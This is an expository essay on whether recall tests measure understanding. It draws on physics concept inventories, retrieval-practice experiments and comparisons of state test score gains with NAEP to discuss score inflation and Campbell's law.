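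The wrong answers match beliefs that students bring from everyday life. A student who chooses the first or fourth answer probably thinks that a heavier object exerts more force, and one who chooses the third probably thinks that obstacles don't exert forces at all. A student who consistently follows common sense can therefore score less than the 20 percent expected from guessing.

In regular first-year physics classes at Arizona high schools, the average score rose from 27 percent before the course to 48 percent after it. Hestenes and colleagues treat about 80 percent as the threshold for thinking about forces as Newton did. Some physicists dispute whether a high score shows that a student has a single, coherent idea of force. Low scores are much less disputed, because the questions need no calculation and most physicists find them very easy.

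Eric Mazur gave an earlier version of this test to his class at Harvard in 1990. Mazur (1997) recalls in *Peer Instruction* that one student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or according to how she thought about these things. Her question raises a problem for Skycak's claim that people who have only memorised something haven't stored enough. She had apparently stored two answers, and the one from her physics lessons had not replaced her earlier one.

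Retellings have exaggerated the story. Harvard Magazine reports that two thirds of the class still thought about motion as Aristotle had. But *Peer Instruction*, a later paper with the same title as the book, reports that the class averaged 78 percent on the Force Concept Inventory that year (Crouch and Mazur, 2001). Both figures might be right if "two thirds" means everyone who scored below some demanding threshold. An average of 78 percent is still disappointing for Harvard students on such elementary questions, especially since later classes scored about 70 percent before the course began.

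Mazur then tested the same students on both kinds of question by including two problems on electric circuits in a 1991 exam. In the conventional one, students had to calculate a current and a voltage by setting up and solving two equations. The other showed three identical bulbs connected in a row to a battery, with a switch that, when closed, gave the current an easy path around one of them. Students had to predict how closing the switch would affect the circuit, including the brightness of the bulbs and the current. Most physicists would consider the second problem easier because it needs no calculation.

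The students averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the calculation and 4.9 on the question about bulbs. More than 40 percent thought that closing the switch would not change the current from the battery. Fifty-two percent of the students scored within three points of each other on the two problems, while 39 percent did substantially worse on the bulbs and 9 percent did substantially worse on the calculation. Some students who got full marks for the calculation got none for the bulbs.

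### Whole courses

Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students, who had taken the Force Concept Inventory or its predecessor before and after the course. To compare classes that started at different levels, he used the normalised gain, which is the fraction of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

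normalised gain = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

Here "pre" and "post" are the class's average percentages before and after the course. A class that goes from 40 to 70 percent has a normalised gain of 30/60, or 0.5, and so does one that goes from 70 to 85 percent (15/30). In Hake's data, the normalised gain had almost no correlation with the starting score.

Fourteen of the courses relied on lectures, laboratory exercises with step-by-step instructions and exams made up of standard problems. Their average gain was 0.23, and none reached 0.3. In the other 48, students spent much of their time discussing ideas and getting immediate feedback, and the average gain was 0.48. Hake had asked teachers to send him their results, and he acknowledges that this favoured courses that had gone well, so his averages may not hold for physics courses in general. But this selection would be more likely to hide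 poor results than to create them, so the low gains in the traditional courses are hard to dismiss. Students could evidently complete a course of lectures and standard problems and still get wrong most of the questions they had missed at the start.

Hake also found a very strong correlation, 0.91, between courses' average scores on the Force Concept Inventory and on the Mechanics Baseline Test, which looks more like an ordinary problem-solving exam. Individual students' scores may have agreed less closely, because averaging over a class removes most of the differences between its members. It can hide both students who can calculate but don't understand and students who understand but make mistakes in calculation. The Baseline test also requires more understanding than most problem-solving exams.

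Even classes with the same average on one test can have different averages on another. In data that Hestenes and colleagues published, two university courses both averaged 63 percent on the Force Concept Inventory, but one averaged 61 percent on the Baseline test and the other 48 percent.

At Harvard, Mazur changed his course so that students spent part of each lecture discussing conceptual questions with their neighbours. Crouch and Mazur report that the normalised gain rose from about 0.25 in 1990 (using a starting score estimated from later classes) to 0.49 in 1991 and 0.74 in 1997. Scores on the Baseline questions that needed algebra were 62, 66 and 73 percent in the same years. Each year's students were different, and the course changed in several ways. But the 1990 calculation scores gave little indication of how much more the students could have understood.

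### Practice at solving problems

Students can solve many physics problems without coming to understand the concepts. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied students in South Korea who had each solved, by their own estimates, 300 to 2,900 physics problems, about 1,500 on average. The students had little trouble with formulas or mathematics, but they still had many of the usual conceptual difficulties with basic mechanics. Those who had solved more problems understood the concepts little better than those who had solved fewer.

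Given the study's results, another thousand problems of the same kind are unlikely to do much to remove the misconceptions. But the study can't show that problems are useless, because even the student with the least practice had solved 300, and most of the benefit may come before that point. The students' estimates were also probably inaccurate, which would weaken any correlation.

Chemistry teachers have studied the same gap by pairing a calculation with a conceptual question on the same topic. One pair covers reactions in which one ingredient runs out first. In the calculation, students work out what happens when two moles of hydrogen react with two moles of oxygen to make water (a mole is a fixed, very large number of particles). The hydrogen runs out, and one mole of oxygen is left over. In the conceptual question, students see squares and circles before and after a reaction and identify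 the equation that describes it. A student can solve the calculation by following a procedure for ratios, without picturing any molecules. University students in the United States, Israel and South Korea have generally done better on the calculations than on the conceptual questions.

A student who understands gases may still misread a diagram that shows a gas as dots in a box. One way to check for this is to ask the same students about the gas in several ways. In *Concept Learning versus Problem Solving*, Sanger, Vaughn and Binkley (2013) took a well-known diagram question and added questions about the speed of the particles, the pressure and whether the substance was still a gas.

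All these studies are about students who solve routine problems without understanding them, which is related to rote recall but isn't the same thing. To calculate the current in a new circuit, a student has to recognise the type of problem, choose the right equations and solve them, which takes more than reciting a law. If students can do even this without much understanding, reciting the law is unlikely to be a better sign of understanding, but Mazur, Hake, and Kim and Pak did not test recitation.

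### Correcting for unreliable tests

Mazur's circuit scores come from one question of each kind, although he found the same trend in many similar pairs of questions later that semester. A student might misread a single question or make an algebra mistake, and such chance errors make two abilities look less closely related than they are. Spearman worked out a correction for this in 1904.

Let a recall score X again be a stable part T plus a random error E, and let a score Y on a test of understanding be a stable part U plus a random error F. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they don't change the covariance of X and Y, which measures how much the two scores vary together. But they do increase each score's standard deviation, which measures its spread. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so random errors make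 it smaller.

Since reliability is Var(T)/Var(X), the standard deviation of T is the standard deviation of X multiplied by the square root of X's reliability, and the same goes for U and Y. Using the smaller standard deviations gives Spearman's formula:

correlation of T and U = correlation of X and Y / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose scores on a recall test and a test of understanding correlate at 0.60, and the tests' reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.75. These are realistic figures for school tests (Recht and Leslie's baseball test had a reliability of 0.81). Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.75), or about 0.77.

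The square of a correlation is the proportion of variance that two measures share. Here that share is 0.60, so about 40 percent of the variation in understanding is unrelated to differences in recall. Without the correction for test unreliability, the unrelated portion would have seemed to be 64 percent. Unreliable tests therefore explain some of it, but much would remain even if the tests were perfectly reliable.

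The correction can also overstate the link between recall and understanding. If pupils take both tests on the same morning, a bad night's sleep may lower both scores, so the errors are no longer independent. Part of the 0.60 would then come from tiredness, and the true link would be weaker than 0.77.

### Groups and individuals

The teacher can't predict understanding as well as a correlation of 0.77 would allow, because she has only the pupils' quiz scores and not the stable part of their recall. To find how well an actual quiz score predicts understanding, she should correct only for errors in the test of understanding, which gives 0.60 / √0.75, or about 0.69.

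Suppose a teacher has 100 pupils and gives the 20 places in the advanced class to those with the highest quiz scores. If scores and understanding both follow a bell curve, about 11 of those chosen would be among the 20 pupils who understand most. Choosing at random would find about four. The quiz is useful, but about nine places would still go to the wrong pupils.

Quiz scores are better for comparing groups than for predicting one pupil's understanding. On average, the 20 pupils with the highest scores would understand the material better than the 20 with the lowest, by almost two standard deviations, which is a very large difference. But a pupil who beats 84 percent of the others on the quiz could plausibly be anywhere from the 24th to the 98th percentile for understanding.

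Testing more pupils makes a group's average more precise, but it doesn't help with judging an individual pupil or make comparisons between schools reliable. If one school spends its history lessons on dates and another on causes, the difference between recall and understanding won't average out, because it goes in the same direction for nearly every pupil in a school.

### When recall is a good indicator

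A recall test is most useful for judging understanding when the people taking it vary widely in how much they know. A quiz on basic anatomy would easily separate surgeons from people who have never studied medicine, and the surgeons would also understand far more. Among surgeons alone, the same quiz might barely help identify who understands most. Suppose the teacher in the example above gives both tests only to a group whose recall scores are half as spread out as those of the whole school. The observed correlation would fall from 0.60 to about 0.35, even though the tests and the relationship between them had not changed.

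Preparing specifically for a test can also weaken the link between recall and understanding. The two normally go together because things like reading a lot of history improve both. If pupils spend the weekend memorising the twenty dates on the test, their scores mostly reflect that memorising instead.

Recall is most informative about understanding when people learn the facts mainly by using them. The pupils who knew baseball had probably learned much of it from playing and watching games, so they had met each rule in situations where it mattered. Few people learn what a sacrifice fly is without also learning why a batter would want to hit one. People likewise learn most of their words from reading and conversation. But a student can easily memorize Newton's third law without changing how they think about trucks and cars.

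## Does improving recall improve understanding?

Suppose the history teacher's tests of recall and understanding correlate at 0.60. A pupil who is one standard deviation above average in recall is then, on average, 0.6 standard deviations above average in understanding. The correlation only compares pupils with each other, so it doesn't show that drilling the class on dates until their recall rose by one standard deviation would raise their understanding by 0.6 standard deviations.

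### Correlation and cause

In one hypothetical school, pupils differ in how much history they read. Reading improves both recall and understanding, but neither affects the other. If recall and understanding each correlate with reading at 0.775, they correlate with each other at 0.775 × 0.775, or 0.60. In a second school, pupils use the dates they know to work out why events happened, and each gain of one standard deviation in recall raises understanding by 0.6 standard deviations.

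The correlation would be the same in both schools, but drilling dates would raise understanding by 0.6 standard deviations in the second school and not at all in the first. Drilling would also fail if understanding improved recall but recall did not improve understanding. Chess experts, for example, seem to remember positions because they understand them.

A proxy can therefore correlate with a goal across people even if raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. Holding a candle under a thermometer, for example, raises its reading but barely warms the room. To find out whether the same is true of recall, researchers have to raise some people's recall and see whether their understanding improves too. They assign people to groups at random so that, on average, the groups don't differ in how much they read or how hard they work.

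A method that raises recall might improve understanding directly. Pupils who write down everything they remember about the French Revolution, for example, also have to put the events in order, which might help them understand it even if they don't remember more afterwards. If their recall and understanding scores both rise, the teacher has found a useful method, but she still doesn't know whether better recall improved their understanding.

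### Retrieval practice and concept maps

Psychologists have studied retrieval practice more than any other method of improving recall. In retrieval practice, learners recall material from memory, for instance by taking a quiz, instead of rereading it. Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, count more than 200 studies of its benefits for memory, the earliest from 1909. In a typical experiment, everyone studies some material, one group practises recalling it while another rereads it, and both take a final test. Most of these studies use the same questions for practice and the final test, so they can't show whether people understand the material better.

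*Retrieval Practice Produces More Learning than Elaborative Studying with Concept Mapping* (Karpicke and Blunt, 2011) included questions that required more than recall. It also compared retrieval with concept mapping, in which students draw a diagram linking related ideas in a text. Eighty students at Purdue University read a 276-word text about sea otters for five minutes. One group of 20 stopped there, and another read the text for three more five-minute periods. A third group spent 25 minutes drawing a concept map with the text in front of them. The fourth spent ten minutes typing everything they could remember, reread the text for five minutes and spent ten more minutes recalling it.

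A week later, the retrieval group scored 67 percent on a short-answer test. The rereaders scored 49 percent, the mappers 45 percent and those who had read the text once 27 percent. Retrieval beat mapping by 1.5 standard deviations, a very large difference for a study method. Yet at the end of the first session, the retrieval group had predicted that they would remember 58 percent of the text, the lowest of the four groups, while the rereaders had predicted 79 percent.

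Only two of the sixteen questions required an inference, and they were worth 4 of the 25 points. One asked what would happen if sea otters disappeared from their environment. The expected answer was that there would be more of the invertebrates that destroy kelp and seaweed, because fewer otters would be eating them. A student who remembered what otters eat could infer this in only a step or two.

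In a second experiment, 120 students each drew a concept map of one text and practised recalling another, on subjects such as digestion and blood. Half of them took a short-answer test a week later, with four inference questions on each text. They scored 73 percent on the text they had recalled and 54 percent on the one they had mapped, and recall had the advantage on both inference questions and questions about stated facts. The other half drew concept maps from memory. Even on this test, they did better on the text they had practised recalling (44 percent against 28).

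### The dispute over the result

Joel Mintzes and colleagues, who use concept maps in science teaching, objected that the students had too little training in drawing the maps and more experience with recall. They also questioned whether a test after one week had measured meaningful learning. In a *Response to Comment* (2011), Karpicke and Blunt pointed out that some of these critics had earlier written that nearly all college students could learn to make a simple map in one 50-minute class. Karpicke and Blunt could find no experiment that tested whether the amount of training mattered. They added that their critics had regularly used concept maps to measure meaningful learning, as the second experiment had. They predicted that the advantage of retrieval would grow with a longer delay, because retrieval practice slows forgetting.

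These are good answers, but a later criticism is harder to dismiss. Mayrhofer, Kuhbandner and Frischholz (2023), in *Re-examining the testing effect as a learning strategy*, noticed that the retrieval group had not only recalled the text twice but also spent five minutes in between studying it again for the test. The mappers had no such period and had spent any spare time checking their maps. Mayrhofer and colleagues repeated the sea otter experiment in German with 230 people and added two groups. They told both new groups to put as much of the text as possible into their maps, and had one group spend the last five minutes memorising the map.

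| What people did after the first reading | Score on stated facts | Score on inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled, reread, recalled | 73% | 71% |
| Drew a map | 59% | 75% |
| Drew as full a map as possible | 62% | 81% |
| Drew as full a map as possible, then memorised it | 70% | 79% |

Once the mappers had time to memorise, the retrieval group's advantage on stated facts shrank to three points, which could easily be chance. Mayrhofer and colleagues conclude that the original advantage came from memorising rather than retrieval.

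That conclusion is probably too strong. In the original experiment, the rereaders spent 20 minutes with the text, twice as long as the retrieval group, and still scored 18 points lower, though their whole session was ten minutes shorter. People given five minutes to memorise a map may also look away and test themselves, which is retrieval practice. But the later experiment shows that mapping followed by some memorising can help people remember facts after a week about as well as recall does.

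The retrieval group did worse on the inference questions than the three mapping groups combined, which averaged 78 percent. If that result is right, the group that recalled the most facts was the worst at drawing conclusions from them. But the difference was about 0.3 of a point out of four, and Mayrhofer and colleagues warn against concluding much from two questions. They also cite an experiment by Lechuga and colleagues (2015) that used the original procedure, in which the retrieval group scored 0.62 standard deviations higher on inferences and 0.96 higher on stated facts.

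### When practice transfers

A few questions about sea otters are too little evidence to show whether retrieval practice helps people do more than repeat what they practised. Pan and Rickard combined 192 results from 122 experiments, with 10,382 participants, in which the final test differed in some way from the practice. Most of the comparison groups had reread the material. On average, retrieval practice raised scores by 0.40 standard deviations, so the average person in the retrieval group scored higher than about 66 percent of the comparison group.

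Pan and Rickard used a broad definition of transfer, and the benefit varied a great deal with the kind of change.

| What changed between practice and final test | Average gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The hint, with the same word as the answer (first "mother", then "father", for "child") | 0.61 |
| The format, such as from multiple choice to short answer | 0.58 |
| The task, which now required applying the material or drawing inferences | 0.32 |
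| The material, which people had read but not practised | 0.16 |
| The part of a fact that people had to supply | 0.06 |

The last two gains are small enough to be due to chance. Someone who has practised recalling where the Allied operation Overlord began is apparently no better at recalling who led it than someone who only reread the text. If so, practising the date of a battle is unlikely to help a pupil name the generals, let alone explain why they fought.

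The gain of 0.32 on application and inference questions is the most relevant to understanding. It comes from 17 papers and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.56, so retrieval practice probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Across all the experiments, gains were larger when the final test called for the same answers as the practice, when people did well during the practice, and when the practice included elaboration. Elaboration meant explaining an answer, thinking of everything related to it, or getting feedback that went beyond the correct answer. When the answers were the same and the practice included elaboration, the estimated gain was 0.78. With neither, it was 0.21, and it fell to about zero when Pan and Rickard adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Retrieving an isolated answer may therefore do little to improve anything beyond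 recall of that answer.

Pan and Rickard also looked at 81 comparisons in which researchers measured gains on both practised and changed questions. The gain was smaller on the changed questions in 56 of them. Overall, the two gains were at best weakly correlated, and there was no visible correlation for the kinds of transfer that usually required new answers.

This is close to a direct test of whether recall, as a proxy for understanding, improves along with it. If better recall produced transfer, the experiments that improved recall most should usually have improved transfer most. But many of the experiments were small, so chance errors may be hiding part of the correlation.

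### Fact quizzes and harder quizzes

If elaboration helps, the kind of question a teacher asks may matter more than how often she asks pupils to remember something. Agarwal (2019), in *Retrieval practice & Bloom's taxonomy*, compared quizzes with fact questions, higher-order questions from the upper levels of the taxonomy, or both. She had described the three experiments in her doctoral dissertation, *Examining the Relationship Between Fact Learning and Higher Order Learning* (2011). In two of them, college students read long passages. In the third, sixth-graders at an Illinois middle school studied chapters of their textbook. Everyone took a final test with both kinds of questions two days after the quizzes.

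Fact quizzes raised scores on fact questions but not on higher-order ones. Higher-order quizzes and mixed quizzes did raise higher-order scores, but higher-order quizzes didn't improve the college students' memory for facts. Psychologists call this pattern transfer-appropriate processing, meaning that people do best on a test that requires the same kind of thinking as their practice. Mixed quizzes worked best for the sixth-graders, though only slightly better than higher-order ones.

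This is discouraging for a teacher who hopes that drilling facts will improve understanding. The fact quizzes improved recall but not reasoning, so she could not have told from higher fact scores whether her pupils had become better at using the facts.

The success of the higher-order quizzes may not reflect better understanding. The college students' final test used reworded versions of the quiz questions, so a student who had worked out an answer on the first day might have recalled that conclusion two days later instead of reasoning it out again.

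### Facts without the connections between them

Agarwal's students had all read a text that explained how the facts were related. In *Some Assembly Required*, Motz, Chinni and colleagues (2025) examined what people can do with facts they have learned only by answering questions. The researchers recruited 254 psychology students for an online experiment with folktales, historical narratives and science texts.

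For each text, some students answered eight multiple-choice questions about facts, saw the correct answers and wrote a summary, but never saw the text. Others read the text and explained each paragraph in their own words, a method psychologists call self-explanation. Each inference question depended on two of the eight facts, so anyone who knew the facts had the information to answer it.

In one folktale, Spider tells his guests to wash their hands before eating. Tortoise washes his in the stream, but he walks on them, so they are dirty again by the time he gets back. The fact questions were what Spider required of his guests and what problem Tortoise had. The inference question was why Tortoise couldn't get anything to eat, and the answer was that he couldn't follow Spider's rule.

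The students who tested themselves learned the facts well, getting 36 percent right on their first attempt and 85 percent a few minutes later. The researchers estimated that these students' odds of answering a fact question correctly were about three and a half times those of the students who had explained the text. On inference questions, their odds were only about an eighth as high. Having to recall the facts again before the inference test didn't help.

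This is good evidence that people can remember two facts without putting them together. It is weaker evidence against self-testing as pupils normally use it, because most of them read or hear something first. The students who explained the text also spent more time on it, typically six minutes against three and a half, and they read a story in which the two facts appeared a few sentences apart. With the science texts, the students who tested themselves did no worse on inferences. Motz and colleagues suggest that the students who explained these texts may have drawn fewer inferences from them, since their explanations were shorter.

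### The case for putting knowledge first

Learning and the Brain's *Factual Knowledge Must (Not?) Precede Higher Order Thinking* contrasts Agarwal's results with a principle from one of Daniel Willingham's books, "Factual knowledge must precede skill." Willingham and others who hold this view have several replies.

Defenders of teaching facts can reply that they never defended isolated facts. According to Agarwal's dissertation, Willingham accepts that merely knowing that George Washington was the first US president does not help anyone understand American government. The fact becomes useful when a pupil connects it with what presidents do. That would explain why a quiz on separate facts failed to improve reasoning, but it also weakens the case for using such a quiz to measure understanding.

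A stronger reply is that the learners in these experiments already knew a lot. Agarwal's students had read the passages or chapters, and the college students had many years of schooling. Quizzing someone again on the rules of baseball probably won't help them follow a game if they already know the rules, but that doesn't show that someone who had never heard of the rules could follow it. Knowing facts might be essential up to a certain point and add little beyond it, and an experiment whose learners start above that point would find no effect.

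The experiments were also short. Supporters of knowledge-first teaching expect its benefits to build over years, as what pupils learn in one course makes the next one easier. Agarwal waited two days before the final test, Karpicke and Blunt a week, and Motz and colleagues a few minutes. None of them then taught the students new material to see who learned it faster.

The results still count against the stricter principle that pupils must master the facts before a teacher asks them to reason. Agarwal's students benefited from higher-order quizzes without taking fact quizzes first. The Learning Scientists' *Retrieval Practice and Bloom's Taxonomy* advises teachers not to hold back higher-order questions out of fear that students need factual ones first. That advice seems right for pupils who have just read about a topic, but much less clearly so for beginners who can't yet follow the reading.

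Agarwal found in her review of the debate that hardly anyone wants schools to teach only facts or only thinking. She quotes Sternberg, Grigorenko and Zhang, who reject the choice between the two but also insist that "one cannot analyze what one knows if one knows nothing."

### What would settle it

A decisive study would have to start with beginners, such as twelve-year-olds studying the history of a country they know almost nothing about. In the first term, all classes would have the same lessons, but researchers would randomly assign each class to spend its quiz time on facts, on explaining and applying ideas, or on a mixture of both. Every class would then get the same demanding lessons on causes and evidence.

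The knowledge-first view predicts that the classes that began with facts will learn more from those later lessons, even if they reason no better at the end of the first term. A study that stopped after one term would miss this. The researchers would therefore need to test recall and understanding at the start, after each term and a year after the course.

The test of understanding would need many inference questions instead of two, about events that none of the classes had studied. Its writers shouldn't know what was in the quizzes, and its markers shouldn't know which class a pupil came from.

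The study would also have to be large. Mayrhofer and colleagues calculate that with 20 people in each group, as in the first sea otter experiment, researchers can reliably detect only differences of more than 0.91 standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would still be useful in a school. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 390 pupils in each group (15.7 / 0.2²) if they could assign pupils individually.

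Assigning whole classes rather than individual pupils requires many more pupils, because those who share a teacher tend to get similar results. If differences between classes account for 15 percent of the variation in scores, and each class has 25 pupils, the required number is multiplied by 1 + 24 × 0.15, or 4.6. Each group would then need about 1,800 pupils, or 72 classes, though adjusting for scores on the first tests would reduce that number.

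If the classes that practised facts still remembered more after a year, but understood no better and had gained no more from the later lessons, drilling facts would be hard to defend as a way to improve understanding. If they had overtaken the other classes in understanding, Agarwal's two-day result would have been a poor basis for deciding how schools should teach beginners.

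## What happens to scores when people prepare for the test?

A researcher studying whether quizzes improve understanding can keep the final test secret, but schools usually can't do this with important exams. Teachers have seen past papers and know roughly what the next one will cover, and they and their pupils may gain a lot from high scores.

### The sampling principle

A score on any test, including the dates quiz, can reflect knowledge of material the test leaves out only if the questions are a fair sample. Eduwonkette (2008), a blogger for Education Week, illustrates this with a vocabulary test from a book by the Harvard testing expert Daniel Koretz. Suppose the test asks for the meanings of 40 words from a list of 10,000, and the teacher hands out those 40 the day before. A student who already knew 28 of them may get all 40 right after learning only 12 new words.

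Something similar can happen without anyone seeing the questions, if the test covers the same topics every year. Suppose a subject has 100 topics, the test always covers the same 20, and pupils know half of those 20 and half of the other 80. Their teacher then spends more time on the 20, until the pupils know them all, and less time on the other 80, so they know five fewer of those.

| | Before | After |
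|---|---|---|
| Tested topics that pupils know (out of 20) | 10 | 20 |
| Other topics that pupils know (out of 80) | 40 | 35 |
| Test score | 50% | 100% |
| Knowledge of the whole subject | 50% | 55% |

The score has risen by 50 percentage points, but knowledge of the subject has risen by only 5. The other 45 points are score inflation, a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in the knowledge people take them to measure. Nobody has cheated, and the pupils do know more than before. The score would fully support the teacher's claim if she said only that they had mastered those 20 topics.

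The amount of inflation also depends on how much each topic matters. Examiners may have chosen the 20 because they are the most important. If those topics make up half of what pupils ought to know, pupils' knowledge of the subject has risen from 50 percent to about 72 percent (half of 100 plus half of 44). That is a much better result for the pupils, though still well below their test score.

If the test covers the same 20 topics every year, a pupil gains five points by learning one of them and nothing by learning any other topic. If the examiners picked 20 topics at random each year, learning any topic would add one point on average. Teachers would then have no reason to favour some topics over others, and the score would stay a fair estimate of what pupils know.

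### Campbell's law and three ways to prepare

In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. This is now known as Campbell's law. In the example above, the score stops reflecting knowledge of the subject, and pupils don't know five topics that they otherwise would have. Campbell's law doesn't predict how large either effect will be.

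Teachers who want higher scores can teach the whole subject better. If their pupils come to know 70 percent of both the tested and untested topics, the score rises to 70 percent and so does their knowledge of the subject. Supporters of holding schools accountable for scores hope teachers will respond this way.

Teachers can also move time from untested topics to tested ones, as in the example. Whether this harms pupils depends on what they miss. Few people would object if a class spent less time on a trivial topic and more on fractions, but a school that cuts science to make room for reading may raise its reading scores while its pupils learn less science.

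A third response is to coach pupils on the form of the questions. In a multiple-choice algebra test, for example, a pupil can try each answer in the equation until one works. A pupil who has learned only this trick will be stuck when a question doesn't list any answers. But a little coaching can make scores more accurate, because some pupils lose marks on material they know when an unfamiliar answer sheet confuses them. Further practice with the format mostly inflates scores. AI developers can get a similar effect by training a model on the format of a benchmark.

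### Checking gains with a second test

Researchers can't tell from scores on a single test which of these responses raised them, so they compare the gains with those on a second test of the same subject that people have little reason to prepare for. They call the first a high-stakes test because its results have consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. They call the second an audit test. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, explain that real gains in a subject should carry over to other tests of it, while gains from manipulating one test should not.

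In the 100-topic example, pupils would average about 55 percent on an audit test of randomly selected topics, which would reveal the inflation. If the audit test covered only topics that the original test left out, their average would fall from 50 percent to 44, even though they had learned more overall. A gap between scores on two tests can therefore come from what the audit test covers as well as from inflation.

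In the United States, researchers mostly use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that covers reading, mathematics and other subjects. In each state, about 1,750 pupils from some 100 schools typically take a given NAEP test. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover much more of the subject. Because NAEP doesn't report scores for individual pupils or schools, teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

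### Kentucky

In the 1990s Kentucky judged its schools with the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), and scores rose quickly. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether pupils had really learned more. Because KIRIS and NAEP tested similar skills, Koretz expected scores on the two tests to move more or less together. *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP.

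*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which teachers gave much more credit for their schools' early gains to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. This is useful evidence because teachers had no obvious reason to play down their own success, although they could only estimate how much each cause had contributed.

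Koretz called the gains on the state test "bogus". That may be fair for reading in those two years, but Kentucky's pupils did improve later. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the state's fourth-grade NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998. Critics had suspected that the scores rose because more pupils with disabilities were left out of the test. A researcher adjusted for this using those pupils' state test results and found a gain as large as the one first reported.

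### Texas

The stakes were even higher for the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Students had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected how the state judged teachers and principals. Scores rose so much that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with NAEP results.

Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders' reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test, TAAS, but by only 0.13 on the national test, NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on TAAS, with gains of up to 0.49, while pupils of colour gained 0.15 on NAEP. NAEP reading scores rose about as much nationally as in Texas.

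The gap between white and black pupils shrank a great deal on TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the TAAS gap was about half the size of the NAEP gap. Some of this difference may have come from TAAS being too easy. Pupils who already score near the maximum can't improve much, so other pupils' scores catch up with theirs. But this limit would also have held down the average gain on TAAS, so without it the average gains on the two tests would have differed even more.

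Texas did make some real progress. Its fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on the NAEP mathematics test from 1992 to 1996, well above the national gain. But their gains on TAAS were larger still, though the available TAAS results cover slightly different years.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took TAAS. Pupils who did well on TAAS mathematics tended to do well on the other mathematics test (a correlation of 0.46), but the correlation between schools' average scores on the two tests was only 0.02. School averages usually agree more closely than individual scores, and they did on the three other tests, where the averages correlated with one another at between 0.71 and 0.88.

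Differences in test preparation could produce this pattern. Coaching that everyone in a school shares needn't change how its pupils rank against each other, but its effect remains in the school's average score, as does the effect of a school's choice to teach dates instead of causes. The 20 schools came from one part of Texas and weren't typical of the state, so Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. With 20 schools, a correlation of 0.02 has a margin of error from roughly −0.4 to 0.5.

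In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) looked at individual questions to find out why scores on the two Texas tests had diverged. NAEP's use of questions that required written answers or let pupils use calculators or rulers didn't explain the gap. Differences in skills and question formats did account for the larger TAAS gains in fourth grade. This is consistent with teachers concentrating on what TAAS tested, and pupils may really have improved at those skills. The same differences couldn't explain the eighth-grade trend.

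### How common is the gap?

Researchers studied Kentucky and Texas partly because their gains looked suspiciously large, so the two states may not be typical. Comparing many states is harder because states usually report the percentage of pupils who reach a "proficient" score, and changes in that percentage depend heavily on where the state sets the mark. Thiessen and colleagues show this with simulated scores from two years. The share of pupils above a mark of 500 rises from 63 to 84 percent, the share above 700 stays at 26 percent, and the share above 800 falls from 5 to 2 percent.

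Ho (2007), in *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, avoided this problem by estimating the probability that a random pupil from the later year would outscore a random pupil from the earlier one, and converting that probability to standard deviations. Between 2003 and 2005, scores in 26 states rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations more on the state's own test than on NAEP. If scores hadn't changed, the later pupil would score higher 50 percent of the time. A rise of 0.08 increases that to about 52 percent. The gap is small, but it built up in only two years.

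*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of state test scores with NAEP scores. It covers 2009 to 2024, excluding the change between 2019 and 2022 because of the pandemic. On average, state scores rose by 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years.

| Period | Comparisons | Average gap in standard deviations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–05 | 82 | 0.08 | Ho |
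| 2005–07 | 89 | 0.04 | Thiessen and colleagues |
| 2009–11 | 133 | 0.07 | reardon and colleagues |
| 2011–13 | 142 | 0.01 | reardon and colleagues |
| 2013–15 | 26 | 0.09 | reardon and colleagues |
| 2015–17 | 105 | 0.04 | reardon and colleagues |
| 2017–19 | 93 | 0.06 | reardon and colleagues |
| 2022–24 | 129 | 0.05 | reardon and colleagues |

Each comparison covers one subject and grade in one state. The methods differ between rows, so small differences in the figures may not mean much. The figure for 2013–15 is especially uncertain because many states were switching to new tests, which left few scores to compare.

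A gap of 0.05 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. If the gap grew by that much every two years, after ten years on the same test the pupil would appear to be at the 60th percentile without any corresponding rise on NAEP. Even a small gap can change whether pupils appear to be improving or declining. In the periods since 2015, state scores rose by an average of 0.03 standard deviations every two years while NAEP scores fell by 0.02.

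These averages don't show how much scores are inflated in any particular state. Reardon and colleagues estimate that more than half of the variation in two-year NAEP changes between states is chance error, because NAEP tests only a sample of pupils. After allowing for errors in both tests, they estimate a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between state and NAEP trends. States that improve more on their own tests therefore usually improve more on NAEP too, which would be surprising if state gains were mostly inflation.

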